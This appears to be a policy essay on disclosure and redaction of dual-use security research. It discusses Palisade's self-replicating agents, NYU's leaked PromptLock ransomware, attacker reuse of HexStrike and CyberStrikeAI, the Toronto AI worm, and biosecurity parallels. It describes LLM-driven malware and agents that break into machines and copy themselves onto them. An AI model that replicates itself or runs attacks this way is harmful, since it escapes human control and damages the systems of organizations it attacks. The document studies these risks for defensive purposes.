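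However, Palisade ran the open-weight models in general-purpose harnesses that anyone can download and that the team had not tuned for the task. The 27-billion-parameter model ran on a processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so the cost would stop few people. A skilled programmer could probably rebuild most of what Palisade released. The release matters more to someone who could not because, as Enemark argued about the flu papers, a clear, complete account reduces the time and skill needed even when it contains nothing new.

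This uplift could also grow after publication, because someone misusing the harness can run it with a newer model. In Palisade's tests, replacing Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.6, released nine months later, raised the success rate from 6% to 81%. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months at hacking, as Barry estimated, one as capable as Opus 4.6 would have arrived by about September 2026. A team that judges its code harmless because today's downloadable models fail two times in three may be wrong within the year. However, once a model is good enough to write its own harness, the published one adds little.

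Palisade could have published only its vulnerable websites, the table of results and a full account of the limits, and shared the prompts, the copying code and the detailed records with vetted defenders. Skeptics could still have built their own agents and tested the claim against the same targets. But outsiders would have found it harder to tell whether a different result came from the model or from their own harness, which was the problem Pan and colleagues had with OpenAI and Google. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) accepted that kind of loss a month after Palisade's release, when they withheld key details of their own AI worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Some attackers have picked up tools that researchers published, and whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends partly on how often that happens.

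## A ransomware prototype that got out, and later use of published tools

In August 2025, a ransomware prototype built by researchers at New York University (NYU) became public at a time they did not choose. Ransomware is malicious software that steals or locks a victim's files so its operator can demand money. The team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products and lets security companies examine the submitted files. ESET, a Slovak security company, found it there, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

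### What the team built and meant to publish

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, tested whether a language model could run an entire ransomware attack without a human operator. Their program carried written instructions instead of the malicious code that ransomware ordinarily carries, and an open-weight model wrote the code during the attack. They tested two OpenAI models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on a simulated personal computer, company server and embedded controller. The models identified 63% to 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the system, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. A complete run would have cost about $0.70 at a commercial model's prices.

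The prototype was far from a complete criminal tool. The team assumed that an attacker had already got it onto the victim's computer, and gave it no way to spread to other machines and no advanced means of hiding from security software. The smaller model followed the intended method correctly in only one of the eight cases where it encrypted the server's files.

Raz and colleagues planned a light form of redaction, and their paper still explains the design at length. Raz, a doctoral student, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had withheld many of its scripts, its requests to the model and its records of the program's behavior, for fear that attackers would use them. In the paper, the team wrote that "no usable ransomware samples were released" and that it had never deployed the models' output outside controlled test environments.

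But the team had uploaded the program itself during final testing. ESET (2025) listed seven samples, including versions for Windows and Linux, and published digital fingerprints that analysts can use to find them. ESET also recovered the instructions inside the program and published an image of one. As a result, ESET rather than the team decided how much of that material the public would see.

Whether the team's statement was accurate depends on what "usable" means. NYU maintains that the program doesn't work outside the laboratory. Anton Cherepanov, the ESET researcher who found it, said in an interview with ESET that the current version did not pose a serious threat. The samples also used the smaller model, which usually got the encryption wrong. Still, the team did not mention the upload in its disclosure statement, and someone who read only that statement would assume that no copy had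 left NYU.

### How mistaken the alarm was

ESET called PromptLock malware, and in a press release of August 27, ESET (2025) described it as "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate." But in the same release ESET called it a proof of concept, and Cherepanov told CyberScoop, before anyone had identified the authors, that ESET had seen no evidence of its use in an attack. Later accounts make ESET's error sound simpler than it was. iTnews reported that ESET had taken the files for functional ransomware from malicious actors, and NYU likewise described analysts as mistaking its prototype for real malware.

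The program's instructions also included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified creator. This was a clue that the program wasn't built for real attacks, since a criminal would have little reason to want ransom payments sent there.

ESET's main mistake was to present a program of unknown origin as a sign of what criminals were doing. It had little time to find out more before its announcement. CyberScoop dates the discovery to August 25, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) puts it on the morning of August 26, with the announcement later that day. ESET knew only one thing about the source, that somebody in the United States had uploaded the files. It learned that the program came from NYU two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*,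 and added a correction to its report on September 3.

In a similar case the year before, ESET (2024) reported the first Linux bootkit of its kind. A bootkit is malware that takes control before the operating system starts. As with the ransomware, ESET suspected a proof of concept. It later learned that the bootkit had probably been made by cybersecurity students in a South Korean training program, who said that a few samples had got out before their planned conference talk.

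### What the alarm achieved and what it cost

Raz told CyberScoop that the discovery was "a stroke of luck." People had started discussing defenses, and the program got wide coverage because criminals seemed to have it. Raz said that no major antivirus product had flagged the files when the team uploaded them. In response to the discovery, ESET added PromptLock to its catalog of known malware, and Splunk covered it as a threat to look for in an *Analytics Story*, a page for security teams.

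That work mostly protects people from a prototype that nobody was using in attacks. Raz and colleagues had argued that their method would defeat traditional defenses because the model writes different code each time. Cherepanov pointed out that the program requesting the code stays the same, so security software can recognize it. Both can be right, since antivirus companies can easily block a file once they have a copy but may miss a new program built on the same idea. The paper's broader advice, such as monitoring access to sensitive files and restricting connections to AI services, would help against new programs too. Defenders could have followed that advice without seeing the leaked files. The leak mainly added publicity, much of which depended on a misunderstanding.

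The misunderstanding also confused the record of what criminals do with AI. In its summary of the second half of 2025, ESET still used PromptLock as its example of AI-powered malware moving "from theory to reality," without mentioning NYU. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists PromptLock among five malware families, describing it as "experimental" and a proof of concept, also without mentioning NYU. Anyone using that list to count the malware attackers are developing would count one too many unless they knew that PromptLock came from the university.

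Google had seen three of the other four in real operations. In June 2025, two months before ESET found PromptLock, Google identified malware that a Russian government hacking group was using against Ukraine. The malware used an open-weight model from Alibaba to generate commands for collecting documents. It wasn't ransomware and did much less than the NYU program, but it shows that capable attackers already had the idea of letting a model write commands during an attack, so the leaked prototype probably added little for them.

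### HexStrike AI

Most of the evidence that attackers use openly released tools involves software that its developers meant people to use. HexStrike AI, for example, is a harness that lets a language model direct a large collection of security programs. It helps professionals test a company's defenses with the company's permission, and anyone can download it.

The first reports of misuse relied on forum talk. The security company Check Point Research described "dark web chatter" about using the tool against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment (*Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits*, 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), forum users claimed to have exploited three of these flaws with it, and some offered apparently vulnerable systems for sale. The public evidence consisted of screenshots of posts by what iTnews called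 "alleged threat actors" (*Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*), and sellers on a criminal forum have a reason to exaggerate.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, Check Point noted that attackers were already exploiting one of the Citrix flaws and predicted that HexStrike would increase the volume of attacks within days. But attacks on a flaw don't show which tool the attackers used. The timing is also uncertain, because Check Point said the chatter began within hours of the tool's release, whereas Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* said HexStrike had been public for about a month.

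The AI-generated summary in OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, omits these qualifications and attributes "real-world security breaches" to the tool. Someone who consulted only the database would mistake boasts on a forum for confirmed attacks.

Better evidence came in 2026. In February, Google reported that an actor based in China had tested HexStrike with Google's Gemini model while studying ways to attack specific American targets, according to UC Today's *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google’s AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant*. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked actor that had deployed HexStrike and another agent tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The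 actor used HexStrike to map what it could attack and Strix to find and confirm weaknesses.

This is an observed case of someone using the tools against real organizations without permission. Google does not say whether the actor broke into either one. It infers from how the actor combined the tools that such tools can expand this kind of searching with little human oversight.

### CyberStrikeAI

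CyberStrikeAI, which combines an AI system with more than 100 security programs, became public on November 8, 2025. Amazon's security researchers later described an AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks, and shared an internet address the attacker had used. The security company Team Cymru reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that a server at this address was running CyberStrikeAI and had exchanged traffic with a FortiGate device. Team Cymru last saw the tool there on January 30, 2026.

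The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks." That is plausible, but Team Cymru's evidence shows only that the tool was on a machine that took part in the campaign. Other software on that machine could have done the scanning. Records from the server or from a victim could show which software was used.

Team Cymru also found the tool at 20 other addresses between January 20 and February 26. It called this a sharp increase in operational use and expected adoption to accelerate, but it did not connect any of the addresses to an attack. Some may belong to legitimate testers or to people trying out new software, and one person can use several addresses.

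The company also inferred that Chinese state hackers were likely to adopt CyberStrikeAI, because its developer had dealings with organizations linked to China's Ministry of State Security. It had not seen these hackers use the tool. The only campaign it could connect to CyberStrikeAI was the work of a suspected Russian speaker. If that identification is right, a tool from a developer in China reached a Russian-speaking attacker within weeks, without the two needing to know each other.

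### What reuse does and doesn't show

The two cases show that some attackers adopt open agent tools within months, but not how often this happens or how much damage it does. Open tools may also be easier to detect. Team Cymru found the CyberStrikeAI servers because the software sends identifying text to anyone who scans the address, which an attacker's private harness would not do. This could make open tools look like a larger share of attackers' equipment than they are, although the count would also miss any attacker who hides the identifying text.

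HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI also differ from what most research teams would publish. CyberStrikeAI has a dashboard and ready-made roles for different kinds of test, and its developer wanted people to run it. A prototype for a paper only has to work long enough to produce the results. The NYU program could not get into a computer by itself, and none of these reports describes an attacker using a prototype from an academic paper. Palisade's release of its self-replication code falls in between, because it included working software but the targets were websites the team had built. The HexStrike evidence becomes more relevant as a team makes its code easier to install and adapt.

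Attackers who used a published tool might have managed without it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, investigated by Google, who did not use one. After breaking into an organization's cloud systems, this attacker built a group of agents from a general AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, and compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. HexStrike may have saved its users days of work, or only an afternoon's. The reports don't compare what attackers could do with and without the tool, so they can't support an estimate of uplift.

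### File handling as part of publication

The NYU team considered what to leave out of its paper, but it lost control of the program by uploading it to VirusTotal as a routine test. Cherepanov reviews new VirusTotal uploads every day for his job, so uploading the prototype amounted to sending it to the security industry. The team worked under its university's ethical guidelines, but a review that covers only the experiment and the manuscript could easily miss a test upload.

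A team that intends to withhold its code has to decide before the experiment where each file may go. Giving a copy to any outside service counts as sharing it, whether the service scans for malware, stores backups or hosts code. To test whether antivirus software detects a prototype, the team can install several products on an isolated machine and stop them from sending samples to their makers. The team can also make the prototype depend on a server that the team controls and can switch off, so that a stray copy is less useful.

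If the team has to send a file out, it can put its name and a telephone number inside and keep a list of the file's fingerprints. iTnews reports that the NYU researchers had not clearly marked the prototype's academic origins. A label would have given ESET someone to call before making an announcement, though ESET would still have had to check it, because criminals could put a false label on their own malware. A label also would not stop a criminal from using the file.

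## An AI worm described with key details removed

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). WannaCry exploited a single flaw, so one software update could protect a machine from it. On June 2, 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow described a worm that no single update can stop, because it uses an open-weight model to plan a different attack for each machine it targets. They published their results and a frank account of the limits, but withheld the code, much of the design and the name of the model.

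### Fifteen runs on an undefended network

Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. In each of 15 trials, they started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and got copies of itself running on 20.4 (62%).

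Press accounts give slightly different figures. Goldman (2026) wrote in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines on the network. The Hacker News (2026) gives roughly the same fraction, but of the machines the worm actively targeted.

Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, estimates from the paper's figures that about 37% of attacks went all the way from finding a weakness to launching a copy. If each attempt independently had a 37% chance, at least one of three attempts on the same machine would succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). The real attempts weren't independent, since some machines were harder to attack than others, but the calculation shows how an unreliable model can still take over most of a network when nobody interferes.

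Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The team gave the worm public information about these flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Goldman writes that the worm could read new warnings online in real time, which it couldn't have done on an isolated network. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* treats internet access as something a worm might gain outside the laboratory.

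The team made the network easy to attack so that they could study the worm's reasoning in isolation. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The results therefore don't show how well the worm would do on a monitored network where most machines are up to date. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network.

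The team gave the worm ready-made software for installing copies of itself, because the model made too many mistakes when it tried unaided. In the 15 main runs, every copy used a shared pool of the laboratory's processors, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a machine it had captured. The team tested this separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. That smaller test is the evidence for one of the paper's most striking claims, that such a worm runs on stolen computing power and so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

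### From university review to a redacted paper

The team worked with the university's research and information security offices and found that this kind of research needed new review processes. Before publishing, it also shared the findings with Canada's national science, security and defense bodies and asked how to release them without helping attackers. Neither the lab's page nor the university's article names these bodies or describes their advice, so readers can't tell whether officials wanted more removed. Canada's defense research agency was a partner in one of the grants that funded the work, so the government wasn't entirely independent, even if a different office gave the advice.

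The team had already limited the danger by building the worm without any way to hide or any of the usual features that make malware hard to remove. Omitting features protects better than redacting a paper, because nobody can steal or leak a feature that doesn't exist. The NYU ransomware team had also redacted its paper, but it lost control of a program it had built.

The public paper omits methodological details, including parts of the harness that guided the model and let it act, and experimental details, including the model's name. Readers can still learn, as Clark notes, that the model was released in 2025 and fits on a single powerful graphics processor, but more than one model matches that description. The paper marks some of its omissions, which helps skeptics see where the evidence is incomplete but also hints to attackers which parts the team considered valuable.

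Guan and colleagues were far more open about the test environment. They described each machine's setup and weakness, so another team could build a similar network. That gives away little, because the weaknesses were already public.

### A vetting process with no opening date

The team will not release its code to the public. Its page said in late June that it was working with the university on a vetting process through which qualified researchers could request the code "for defensive research purposes." iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the process was already established, but the lab was still setting it up. There seems to have been no public notice since then that the process has opened, and there is no sign that an outside researcher has received the code. The university may have granted access privately, but a defender who reads the paper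 today has no published procedure for requesting the code.

The delay isn't surprising, since in 2012 US officials could not find an agency willing to run such a system for the flu papers. The Toronto team, by contrast, has an institution that is prepared to try. Its task is also smaller, because it has only one program to share and no journal is waiting for an answer.

The condition about defensive research could also exclude some of the people whose checks would be most useful. Someone building a tool to detect AI worms would clearly qualify, but someone who doubts the 70% figure and wants to rerun the experiment might not, unless the university counts that as defensive research.

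In October 2026 Nicolas Papernot, the Toronto professor who led the team, told the news agency AFP that governments should make companies report security incidents. He said academics need much more information about incidents, because otherwise they have to spend time understanding a threat before they can work on countermeasures (eNCA, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, 2026). Researchers outside the team could say the same about the worm, because its published description leaves out key details.

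### Wake-up call or laboratory exercise

Gary McGraw, who heads the nonprofit Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos," the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, because the Toronto worm needed only an ordinary model that anyone can download. David Lie, a computer scientist at Toronto, called the study a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Lie was not on the team, but he works at the same university and reviewed the paper before publication, so his endorsement carries less weight than an outsider's would.

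The lab's page says that the world "is not prepared to face" this threat. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, disagreed in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, calling the worm a laboratory proof of concept that the team had tried in a "target-rich" setting. He added that even basic monitoring could flag its scanning and the repeated break-in attempts that made it effective in the laboratory.

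Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, objected to the statement that the worm could target almost any device. He called it "technically correct and emotionally misleading," because outdated software has always left devices open to attack. He still thought the team had done what academics should do by studying a threat in a controlled setting before criminals build it.

The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told Goldman that defenders could detect such a worm by its large model files, as other experts said of Palisade's agents. He added that this advantage would shrink as models get smaller. In the New York Times report that The Star reprinted, Dan Lahav, whose company Irregular studies threats from AI, said that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and can set off security defenses, but that they would improve.

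Accounts differed on whether ordinary defenses would work. Tom Vazdar, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, argued to Live Science that fixing one weakness only sends the worm to another. Papernot told the Times that defending against it would take "a perfectly secure system." But the lab writes on its own page that even basic segmentation, or dividing a network so that machines in one part can't freely reach the rest, would substantially limit the worm's spread. The worm also looks only for known weaknesses and common mistakes such as reused passwords, so an organization that fixed all of these would stop the prototype, though few manage to.

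Several people in the industry accepted the result but weren't surprised by it. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, calls the worm "a confirmation" rather than a breakthrough. Martin Reynolds of the software company Harness says in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that the general move toward autonomous attacks matters more than this worm. If security professionals already expected something like it, they learned little from the paper. But Guan and colleagues were also addressing policymakers. They thought public debate had focused on the most powerful models, with small open-weight ones dismissed as too weak to matter, and their experiment is good evidence against that assumption.

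The Toronto demonstration is much less informative about how much damage such a worm would do. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published threat models connect AI's hacking abilities to the social harm they might cause. The report examines a different danger, that AI will help someone write a rare and very powerful exploit for widely used software. A worm built on such an exploit could spread without any user doing anything. The Toronto worm doesn't need one, but it does need a network full of neglected machines and several days without being noticed.

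### Checking a result without the harness

The critics based their main objections on limits that the team had published, so redaction did not stop outsiders from judging how far the result applies to real companies. In this respect, Guan and colleagues did share enough "to make the threat credible enough for scientific scrutiny," as they say they did.

The result itself is harder for readers to check. Another team could build a similar network and attack it with its own agent. If that agent spread, it would confirm that such a worm is possible, but if it failed, nobody would know whether the Toronto team had exaggerated or had written a better harness.

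The second explanation would be hard to rule out, because Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success mainly to the harness. They argue that earlier tests underestimated small models by running them in simple harnesses. If they are right, this affects how governments and companies should test every open-weight model, and it may be the paper's most useful scientific claim. It is also the claim that readers are least able to check, because the redactions remove the model's name and parts of the harness. Pan and colleagues had the same difficulty with the reassuring results that OpenAI and Google reported, and an alarming result deserves no more trust than those if its method is kept private.

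The Toronto team's account has some support. Because the worm could change its own software, the researchers checked directly whether it had taken over each machine instead of relying on its logs. In separate tests, Palisade's agents also broke into machines and copied a model onto them. This result supports the general claim that open-weight models can do this, but not the Toronto team's figures for 33 machines.

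Confidential review could help further. The Hacker News reported in June that the paper was under peer review. The team calls the released text a "public version of the manuscript," which suggests that a fuller version exists and that a journal's reviewers could read it in confidence. Running the program would be a stronger check than reading a description of it. The team could invite researchers from another university to rerun the worm on the Toronto machines without taking a copy home, change the conditions as they liked and publish what they found. That would answer most doubts about the figures without requiring a permanent system for vetting applicants.

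Clark suggests also using the worm to test new open-weight models. It succeeds often enough to be worrying but fails often enough that better models could score higher. Testers would need access to the harness, because results from different harnesses wouldn't be comparable.

### What the redaction keeps from attackers

About a month before the Toronto paper appeared, Palisade released working code for an agent that breaks into a machine and copies itself. Anyone looking for a starting point already had that code, which limits how much protection the Toronto redaction could provide.

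The redaction may still have been useful. Palisade's targets were websites with one planted weakness each, while the Toronto worm kept spreading for a week among machines of several kinds, so its harness may be considerably more useful to a criminal than Palisade's. Nobody has published a comparison of the two on the same machines, so the size of any advantage is unknown, as is the amount of uplift the redaction prevented.

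Guan and colleagues think that similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminal and state hackers, and that keeping quiet would therefore be unethical. If they are right, those groups don't need the Toronto code, so withholding it does little to stop them. It does more to stop people who could run a finished worm but couldn't design one, since the university says that building one still takes technical expertise. Keeping the worm from them is worthwhile because someone who barely understood it could release it and have no means of stopping it. Papernot told AFP that a human has to launch the worm but that it can then replicate by itself.

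Even with details removed, the paper shows capable attackers that a small downloadable model can drive a worm, and that the harness is where to put their effort. Knowing this may save them more time than knowing the model's name would. The paper also describes enough of the design for Clark to explain over several paragraphs how the worm works. The team argues that defenders can't prepare for a threat nobody has told them about, and that the benefit of warning them outweighed the remaining risk.

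### How long the secret lasts

The model's name is probably losing its value fastest, because the model dates from 2025 and a criminal starting in December 2026 would choose a newer one. Faulty code caused most of the worm's failed break-ins, although the worm had usually found the right weakness and chosen a suitable attack. The team expects such mistakes to become rarer as models get better at programming.

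The harness should stay useful for longer because it makes up for what the model can't do alone, but it too becomes less useful as general-purpose agents improve. Palisade's agents already worked in general-purpose harnesses. An agent that can plan a long attack without special guidance doesn't need the Toronto team's harness, and a good enough programming agent could write a substitute. It's uncertain how soon that will happen, since succeeding against one easy website is much simpler than taking over a network.

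In *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Papernot says that Anthropic's October study of household devices was new because it ran one model across several cheap devices instead of on one powerful machine. His own worm, the Toronto prototype, had needed to find a powerful machine on the network. Other researchers are thus publicly removing limits that the prototype still had.

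Papernot has said he suspects the window for building defenses is closing rapidly, so he presumably doesn't expect the redaction to protect anyone for long. It gives defenders more time, as Keim hoped the redaction of the flu papers would, and the value of that time depends on how many of them can use it. Companies can install updates, enforce strong passwords and divide their networks without seeing any code. But security companies developing software to detect AI worms would want to test it against the worm and altered versions of it. The lab lists traces that its prototype leaves for monitoring software to find, though it warns that a real attacker could remove them. Papernot's lab is working on countermeasures and has everything it needs. Until the university opens the vetting process, other laboratories have to build their own worm first, which leaves them less time to work on defenses.

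### The call for shared standards

Guan and colleagues want teams to follow common procedures. They ask for shared criteria for deciding which technical details to withhold, and for ways to share the rest with vetted researchers who accept agreed conditions. They also want independent experts to review how a team will contain its agent, separately from any review of the scientific results. This review would set minimum requirements for isolating the network, monitoring the agent and shutting it down. It could take place before the experiment, while it can still prevent an escape.

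They suggest borrowing from biosecurity's dual-use reviews and from coordinated disclosure in software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has had time to fix it. An AI worm has no single maker who could issue a fix, and it can move on to other weaknesses. Coordinated disclosure therefore helps a team decide whom to warn first, but not when to release what it has withheld.

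Biosecurity is more useful for deciding what to remove than for arranging vetted access, which US policy still doesn't provide. For example, reviewers who asked the NSABB's 2007 question about what information was already available would have compared the worm's harness with the one Palisade had just released.

The Toronto lab's page does not say when it would stop withholding the details, although the NSABB's guidance called for an endpoint in such cases. A shared standard could require one, for example by having reviewers check every six months whether the best downloadable models still need the worm's harness to do what the worm did.

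## Findings whose key details were withheld

In three cases outside AI agent research, teams announced a finding but withheld the dangerous details. In 2013 a medical journal described a new botulinum toxin without giving its gene sequence. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and their partners published a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, but limited access to the most sensitive data to approved applicants. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day and kept their methods secret. Withholding worked well in the DNA case and badly in the toxin case, and it is too early to judge the cryptography case. Comparing them helps show whether withholding could work for an agent built on an open-weight model.

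### A toxin without its gene sequence

Botulinum toxin causes botulism and is one of the most poisonous substances known. Scientists had known of seven types for more than 40 years. In October 2013, according to WKNO FM's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013), researchers from California's public health department reported a new type that no available treatment could neutralize. They called it type H and published two papers on it in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, but left out the genetic details that would let others make or study the toxin.

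The authors had raised the danger themselves, and the journal waived its rule that authors must release any sequence they describe. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, wrote that they knew of no earlier case in the life sciences of details being redacted for security reasons. Officials had failed to arrange a system for sharing details selectively for the flu papers in 2012, and the journal published without one, so the laboratory that found the toxin largely decided who could study it.

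The journal planned to add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin, according to the health reporter Branswell. This seems better than a fixed date because it ties release to the danger going away. Fouchier, who had led one of the flu studies, thought the team could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, said the discovery was important enough that scientists should know about it.

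Researchers needed the microbe to test whether an antitoxin worked against the toxin. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that the scientist at the center of the dispute had not been sharing materials with other botulinum researchers. For two years he had also ignored federal officials who wanted the microbe for testing vaccines and antitoxins.

ScienceBlog reports that when researchers at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin ran tests, they found that already available antitoxins could block the toxin. The discoverers' own tests in mice had found the opposite. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reports that existing antitoxins were between 20 and more than 500 times less effective against this toxin than against the standard ones, depending on the product.

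The sequence came out on December 11, 2014, 14 months after the redacted papers, when a team led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the microbe's genome in a different journal, in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014). A week later, Connecticut Public (2014) carried an NPR report that the fears about the toxin had proved unfounded. The California laboratory did not publish its own complete genome until August 2021, in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021). The journal's condition applied only to the original papers, so it could not stop another team that had the microbe from publishing.

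Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the flu dispute, wrote that some parts of US policy had worked well in this case and others had not. The redaction kept the sequence out of print while people believed there was no treatment. But it also helped prolong a mistaken alarm, because the scientists who doubted it could not get what they needed to check it.

### The Paraphrase Project

In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, discovered that openly available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening of orders missed them. They asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen thousands of redesigned versions of one well-known toxin, and both suppliers' software let them through. Horvitz and Wittmann describe the work, called the Paraphrase Project, with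 two of their partners in a Microsoft Research podcast.

The team told a few trusted contacts, including White House officials, and said nothing in public. Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The team then tested the fix on other proteins, using 62 toxins that governments already control and 10 viral proteins. Before the fix, some screening programs flagged barely any of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The updated programs flagged more of them.

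Those results depend on computer predictions of which proteins would work. James Diggans of Twist pointed out that nobody could make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they were dangerous. The tests therefore show that screening got better at catching suspicious designs, but not how many real weapons it would have missed.

Around July 2024, the team told the rest of the industry about the discovery through a consortium of more than 40 companies and organizations in 10 countries, and explained where to get the repaired software. The first public version of the paper appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the final one in October 2025. The AI tools remained available to anyone, so somebody else could have made the same discovery before publication. Although nobody could withdraw the tools, a few dozen companies could change their screening without the public knowing anything.

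### Three tiers of access

Deciding what to print took one and a half to two years by Wittmann's account, far longer than the repair. Diggans described the difficulty at a 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted agreed norms for what counts as a significant hazard, so that people would not "talk past each other."

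When the authors submitted the paper to *Science*, its peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. The authors took the problem to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organization, and together they worked out a system of access that the journal accepted. It has three tiers of withheld material:

- the redesigned protein sequences;
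- the sequences together with a record of whether screening caught each one;
- the code that produced the results.

Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, says the team asked how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with starting from the public tools. That comparison also let the team include a good deal in the final paper that the December 2024 version left out. Alexanian says readers found the argument more convincing because it included data.

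Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and an affiliation with a recognizable institution, or a good explanation of why they have none. IBBIS modeled the process on the way DNA companies check their customers, and intends most applicants with a legitimate reason to succeed. Anyone it turns down gets a list of the reasons and can dispute them. This is an advantage over an unexplained refusal from a committee, because a skeptic whom the authors would rather avoid can at least contest the decision.

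The workshop's speakers disagreed about how widely to use such systems. Anthony Gitter, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argued for open science by default, with controlled access only where there is a very specific need. He also noted that many AI developers skip journals and post their work on their own websites, where no editor can ask for conditions. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative favored managed access, with stricter requirements for riskier tools. But she warned that academics and small startups can't afford such systems and said that governments would need to help pay. The Paraphrase team had Microsoft's backing and a willing nonprofit, so its success is weak evidence that a small laboratory could do the same.

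Horvitz says a committee will review requests for access through the IBBIS system "in perpetuity," which is hard to reconcile with how quickly the field moves. By the time the paper appeared, Diggans was already pointing out that the AI tools in the study were two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat it every six months. Material that gives little help to a misuser in 2030 could still require an application. That would be mainly a nuisance as long as legitimate applicants are granted access.

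### The HAWK attack, published with its code

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use these schemes to check that a message or website comes from its apparent source. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most current signature schemes. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

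The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared advance copies with the US government and companies. It then released a full technical paper with code that demonstrates the attack. No deployed system used HAWK, so criminals could not use the code to break into anything. The government was choosing among candidates partly by inviting people to attack them, and reviewers deciding whether HAWK was good enough would have had little use for a secret attack.

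Publishing the code also made the result easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could run it against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered keys. He contrasts this with a second Anthropic result released at the same time, an improved attack on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. That attack would take far too much computation to run, so people have to check the mathematics instead. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the attack.

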